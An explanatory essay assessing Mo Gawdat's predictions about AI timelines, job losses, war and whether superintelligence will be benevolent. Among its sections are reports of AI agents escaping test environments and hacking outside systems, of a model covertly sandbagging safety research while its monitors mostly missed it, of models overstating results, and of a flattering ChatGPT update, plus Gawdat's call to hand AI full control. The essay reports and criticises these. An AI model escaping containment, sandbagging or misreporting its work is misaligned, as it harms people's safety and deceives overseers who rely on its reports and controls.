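AI does much worse at research that no computer can check. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

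AI is already smarter than nearly everyone at some demanding work and weaker than a good researcher at other work, so whether it is smarter overall depends on how much weight each kind gets. The unevenness also matters for Kurzweil's law, which depends on AI speeding up the invention of better AI. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

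### What experts expect

Some of the earliest dates come from the founders of DeepMind. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. He has proposed a hard test for AGI, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive Einstein's general theory of relativity. In November, Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI", a lower bar, a more than 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028, and provisionally 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

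The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations, which change slowly, will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

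These forecasts concern different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. None of them depends on a billionfold gain, and even Erdil's has AI catching up with people well within most readers' lifetimes. Gawdat now distrusts talk of AGI. Vlachakis (2026), reporting from a Barcelona conference for the Greek technology site Techblog, wrote that Gawdat thinks such talk mainly supports the valuations of companies that need to raise huge sums. Gawdat told the audience that AI only has to outperform the average colleague to be useful, and that it already does.

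### Gawdat's dated predictions

Gawdat's predictions about AI's abilities have a mixed record, though he told The Diary of a CEO in August 2025 that *Scary Smart* had been "shockingly accurate".

| Prediction | Where he made it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine is the smartest being on the planet by 2029 | RNZ, October 2021 | Open, and within the range of expert forecasts |
| AI is a billion times smarter by 2049, later 2045 | *Scary Smart*, 2021; The Diary of a CEO, June 2023 | Untestable, because intelligence has no such unit |
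| AGI that is smarter than people by 2025 "at the latest" | Gawdat, speech of May 2023 | Wrong |
| An IQ of 1,600, perhaps within months | The Diary of a CEO, June 2023 | Meaningless; GPT-5 took until August 2025 |
| AI "very soon" discovers things nobody knew | The Diary of a CEO, June 2023 | Right |
| AGI has already arrived | The Diary of a CEO, June 2026 (episode description) | Disputed; Hassabis and Legg still place it in the future |
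| The world is unrecognizable by the end of 2027 | Techblog, September 2026 | Open, but too vague to score |

Gawdat's forecasts were most accurate about the general direction and least accurate when he named a date only a few years away. His 2029 forecast sounded far more extreme in 2021 than it does now, and it may still prove right. If it does, much of the credit would go to Kurzweil, who in 2005 already expected both the hardware and the software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

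### The skeptics of 2021 and 2022

Gawdat's early critics have a mixed record too. Lifewire's *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t Taking Over Anytime Soon, Right?*, a response to his interview with The Times, quoted two critics, neither of whom built AI systems for a living. Sean O'Brien, a visiting fellow at Yale Law School, called AI "woefully inadequate in many domains" and the singularity "a fantasy", and said that AI wasn't close to matching human intelligence. Five years later, AI matches or beats experts in several fields, so he was too confident about the timing. His claim that machines could surpass people in many areas without thinking like them, as a pocket calculator does in arithmetic, was better supported.

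Lian Jye Su, an industry analyst, told Lifewire that most AI still focused on a single task and that the singularity would need "one or two new generations of hardware and software". The first point was fair in 2021, but general-purpose chatbots made it outdated within about two years. The second was vague but compatible with later developments. Su also thought developers would have to give AI complete authority, with no kill switch. AI would need that authority to take control, but it could become smarter than people without it.

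Bengio made the strongest reply. He wrongly described Gawdat as "an office manager at Google", but his argument doesn't depend on that. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for predicting when such advances would come, because research can stall for years or leap ahead after a breakthrough. But he accepted a modest form of the second inevitable. He was confident that people could build AI smarter than themselves, since brains are machines and computers have access to more data and memory. He thought AI "wildly more intelligent than us" was "far from certain".

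Bengio had been as unsure about distant dates as near ones, and ChatGPT's sudden advance then changed his mind about the timing. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and that July he told a US Senate hearing that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might come within years or decades.

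## Will bad things happen, and will the outcome be good?

Most of the "bad things" in Gawdat's third inevitable are things people do to one another with AI. *Scary Smart* describes three kinds, according to a summary by Shortform, a publisher of book guides. People will use AI to gain money and power, for example by spreading disinformation, invading privacy and building weapons. Machines will make mistakes, sometimes because of faulty code and sometimes because they pursue a task regardless of the harm it causes. And human knowledge and art will lose much of their value. Gawdat has since focused more on lost jobs and the power of the few companies that own the technology.

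Gawdat's list doesn't include a robot uprising. In 2023 he told The Diary of a CEO that the chance of killer robots chasing people through the streets was "zero percent". He also described two ways AI might wipe people out for its own reasons. It might remove oxygen from the air to stop its circuits rusting, or clear people out of New York to make room for data centers. He put the chance of these at zero too, at least for "the next 50, 60, 100 years", because he thought people would do something terrible with AI first. For example, a government might start a war at once if it learned that its enemy had given a machine control of the enemy's nuclear weapons.

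That reason can't justify a probability of zero. The probability of a machine takeover is the chance that humanity survives its own misuse of AI, multiplied by the chance that the machines then turn against it. Gawdat expects humanity to survive, so the result is zero only if the second chance is zero. His only grounds for that are the fourth inevitable, the claim that very intelligent machines will not want to destroy anything.

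### Which versions can be tested

The bare claim that bad things will happen is almost impossible to refute, because it has no deadline and any accident confirms it. It was already true when the book came out, since an Uber self-driving test car had killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018.

Gawdat's later predictions are more specific. On The Diary of a CEO in August 2025, he predicted 12 to 15 years of dystopia, with escalating signs in 2026 and "a clear slip" in 2027. Moonstone's *Why AI could change everything we value about work and wealth*, an undated report of his conference talk, says the period could be more disruptive than the Great Depression or the Second World War. The description of his June 2026 podcast episode says 30 percent of jobs will disappear by 2027.

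One of his forecasts with a set date has already failed. In June 2023 he expected "furlough with AI within the next year", like the wages governments paid to idle workers during Covid, but no government introduced it. It is too soon to judge the slip forecast for 2027, though events in 2026 give some early evidence.

### White-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) covered a November report on American employment by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The researchers found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

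These numbers are far below 30 percent. Applied to the US, which has roughly 160 million jobs, Gawdat's forecast means losing about 48 million, more than five times as many as the country lost in the recession that began in 2007. The white-collar shortfall is about 1 percent of all jobs, and total employment rose over the period. The researchers also call AI only a possible cause of the shortfall.

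They do support Gawdat's account of how jobs disappear. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer people, and layoffs contributed little. In 2025 he described a call center that uses AI for the first part of each inquiry and so needs 1,800 agents instead of 2,000. He said he had made up the numbers, but a firm can shrink this way for years without announcing a layoff.

His other example is weaker. He says that he built Emma.love, his relationship service, with a tiny team, and that it would once have needed 350 engineers. But the start-up hasn't destroyed 350 jobs, because nobody would have paid 350 engineers to build it.

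### The war in Iran

Gawdat said in 2025 that the coming dystopia would be superintelligent AI "reporting to stupid leaders", and that there would be more war. The US and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

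Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The software reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

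Armies also bombed the wrong buildings before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA blamed faulty maps. AI's clearest contribution in Iran was speed. A single team checking 1,000 targets one after another would have had less than 90 seconds for each. If the press reports are right, people used a powerful tool faster than they could check its output, which makes Minab a strong example of Gawdat's third inevitable, though one terrible strike is not evidence of a decade of dystopia.

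### Agents that got out

Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

This is a problem for Gawdat's claim that the danger comes only from people. In 2023 Bartlett asked him whether an AI could escape from its servers and copy itself into household robots. "You're assuming an ill intention on the AI side," Gawdat replied, and argued that people with ill intentions would act first. But an agent can escape without ill intent or a criminal's instructions, simply by treating a security barrier as an obstacle to its task.

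*Scary Smart* deals with this better than the interview did. According to Shortform's summary, Gawdat warns that an AI may treat its task as its purpose in life and accept consequences that people would not. In Edinburgh in 2023, he listed three boundaries that he said computer scientists had set and then crossed: keep AI off the open internet, don't teach it to write code, and don't let other AIs develop it. An agent that hacks outside systems depends on the first two having been crossed. Gawdat can fairly say that people created the danger, but they did so by mistake, and machines carried out the harmful acts.

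Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, argued in 2026 that harms like these result from people's choices and are not inevitable. Employers chose not to hire, and commanders chose how carefully to check each target. OpenAI blocked internet access during training only after its models had reached outside services, and it could have done so sooner. Gawdat would accept most of this, since he calls the coming years a "human-induced dystopia". But he then has to show that people will keep choosing badly for 12 to 15 years, and each correction, even a late one, is weak evidence against that.

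### The fourth inevitable

Gawdat's optimism rests on an argument that he gave Bartlett in 2023. It has four steps.

1. People who don't mind destroying things tend to be a little less intelligent than people who do.
2. Machines will be far more intelligent than any person.
3. They will therefore see that destruction is wasteful, and that it is smarter "to create out of abundance" than out of scarcity.
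4. They will therefore refuse destructive orders and spare humanity.

Gawdat imagines someone ordering a machine to kill a million people. The machine asks, "Are you stupid?" It and the enemy's machine then settle the dispute in a microsecond.

In 2025 Gawdat added an argument from physics. He said that everything tends towards disorder and that intelligence creates order. The more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes in creating order, which he calls the "minimum energy principle". He concluded that a superintelligence would not kill a million people, because that would waste energy, explosives, money and people.

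The physical principle of minimum energy doesn't support Gawdat's argument. It describes how a closed system with constant entropy settles into its lowest-energy state, and it implies nothing about what a mind will want. What counts as waste also depends on the goal. A farmer who sprays a field efficiently kills many insects but wastes nothing he values. Gawdat used this example in 2023 to explain how AI might kill people without meaning to.

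Bartlett saw the problem and asked whether an efficient AI would object to people making demands on health services. Gawdat thought it "definitely" would, and that it would stop people flying back and forth between London and California. When Bartlett asked about having children, Gawdat answered that life deals with tigers by making more deer, so the tigers eat the weakest and both species thrive. That outcome is good for deer as a species but not for the weakest deer. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that AI would preserve humanity, not that it would look after each person.

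### Intelligence and goals

The main objection is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, so increasing it makes a machine better at reaching its goal without changing the goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips, even though it understands that people object.

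Gawdat has conceded most of this. He told Bartlett that when intelligent people "still don't give a damn", the cause is their values, not their intelligence. According to Entrepreneurs' Organization, a network of business owners, he has said that people decide by "our value system as informed by our intelligence". If so, the first step of his argument does not support the third, because making a machine more intelligent would not by itself give it better values.

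His best reply is that nobody will choose an AI's goals at random. The thesis is about all possible minds, while developers train real ones on human writing. He pointed out in 2023 that when news of a mass shooting reaches billions of people, most of them condemn it. An AI trained on what people write should learn that condemnation too. This is a good reason to think that today's methods are unlikely to produce a paperclip maximizer. But an AI could know what people condemn without caring about it, as a con artist does.

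Gawdat also gave a weaker reply in 2025, saying that if leaders ordered an AI to shrink the population drastically, it would eventually decide "That's the wrong objective," as any smart person would. But a smart person would reject the order because of values they already hold. For a machine that really had the objective, any change to it would be a failure.

The reply about human writing also makes the good outcome depend on what people teach AI. In the published extract from *Scary Smart*, Gawdat tries to avoid this by writing that AI will find the righteous answer to many questions "on its own" and that people need only "accelerate this path", or at least stop obstructing it. On that view, upbringing affects only how soon the good outcome comes. If the orthogonality thesis is right, upbringing also affects whether it comes at all.

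### A model with ethical doubts

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's newer models did worse on some safety research than on comparable work, and didn't say so. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. An earlier model showed essentially no gap.

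Part of this fits Gawdat's prediction surprisingly well. A more capable machine held back from work that its developers had requested but that it apparently judged to be wrong. OpenAI said that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right.

But the model deliberately worked badly while letting its developers believe it was doing its best, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. In Gawdat's example, the machine openly tells the general that the order is stupid. The model was also holding back on research meant to make AI safer, so its scruples could have left people less safe. The comparison also doesn't show that intelligence caused the change. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards some behaviors over others, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

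### Raising Superman

Gawdat's remedy is for people to act like good parents to AI. He compares AI to the infant Superman, who has enormous power and becomes a hero because his adoptive parents, the Kents, teach him to protect and serve. Greedy parents would have raised a supervillain. Gawdat says AI learns its ethics from how people treat one another and talk to it. He wants people to be kinder online and to treat the machines with love, which he says he feels for them. He calculates that 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people, would be enough, but he didn't explain the calculation to Bartlett.

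The theory is partly right. Much of a language model's training text comes from the internet, so the way people write to one another influences the model. But one person's good manners are a tiny part of that text, and developers filter the text before using it. They then shape the model's behavior much more directly by writing down the values they want, having people or other AI systems compare the model's answers, and training it to produce more answers like those that score well.

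Few people may be involved at this stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used the judgments of about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large but had not had this training. Gawdat told his Edinburgh audience that "the real teachers of AI are not the developers", but he is wrong about this stage, because the developers choose the contractors and write their instructions.

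Ordinary users can influence how an AI behaves when developers let them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated one of ChatGPT's models using, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from millions of users. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said that the ratings had probably helped teach the model to tell users what they wanted to hear.

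Rifkind objects that everybody else would be no easier to change than the few thousand people who direct AI. The way developers train models strengthens this objection, because those few thousand can change a model's behavior in weeks, while everyone else can only nudge it. Gawdat answers that his remedy is "the only way", which would justify trying it but gives no reason to expect success. Anyone who wants AI to have better values would do better to press the companies, through regulators, customers or their own staff, than to hope that 80 million people will behave better on social media.

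### Handing over control

In August 2025, Gawdat told Bartlett that people could no longer escape a dystopia. He still wanted them to show AI their good side, and according to the Moonstone report, he said they could make the dystopia milder and shorter "by engaging". But he had lost some faith in this remedy and now expected giving AI full control to rescue people, calling it "our salvation".

He thinks competition will bring this about, because a leader who lets AI make the important decisions will beat one who doesn't, so every leader will have to do the same. Fortune (2025) quoted his hope that AI would replace "the evil people at the top". The article also cited a 2023 proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an international authority to inspect superintelligence projects. Unlike Gawdat, who wants AI to take over from people, Altman was asking for people to supervise it.

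As an example of this competition, Gawdat said in 2025 that if China hands its nuclear arsenal over to AI, America will have to do the same. In 2023 he had used the same step to explain how people would destroy themselves, because news that a machine controlled an enemy's arsenal might provoke an immediate war. He hasn't explained why he later saw this step as part of the way to utopia.

Bartlett also objected that an American AI leader and a Chinese one would have different orders, and that the country that told its AI to dominate might win. Gawdat agreed that this would happen at first, but he predicted that the competing systems would later become "one brain" working for the prosperity of the whole world. He has also asked governments to build such a system together, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share.

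A good outcome then depends on the machines disobeying the leaders who installed them, and for good reasons. If Gawdat is wrong about that, people may not get a second chance. He said in 2023 that people can regulate AI only until it is smarter than they are, because after that it is like "an angry teenager" who has left the house and won't come back.
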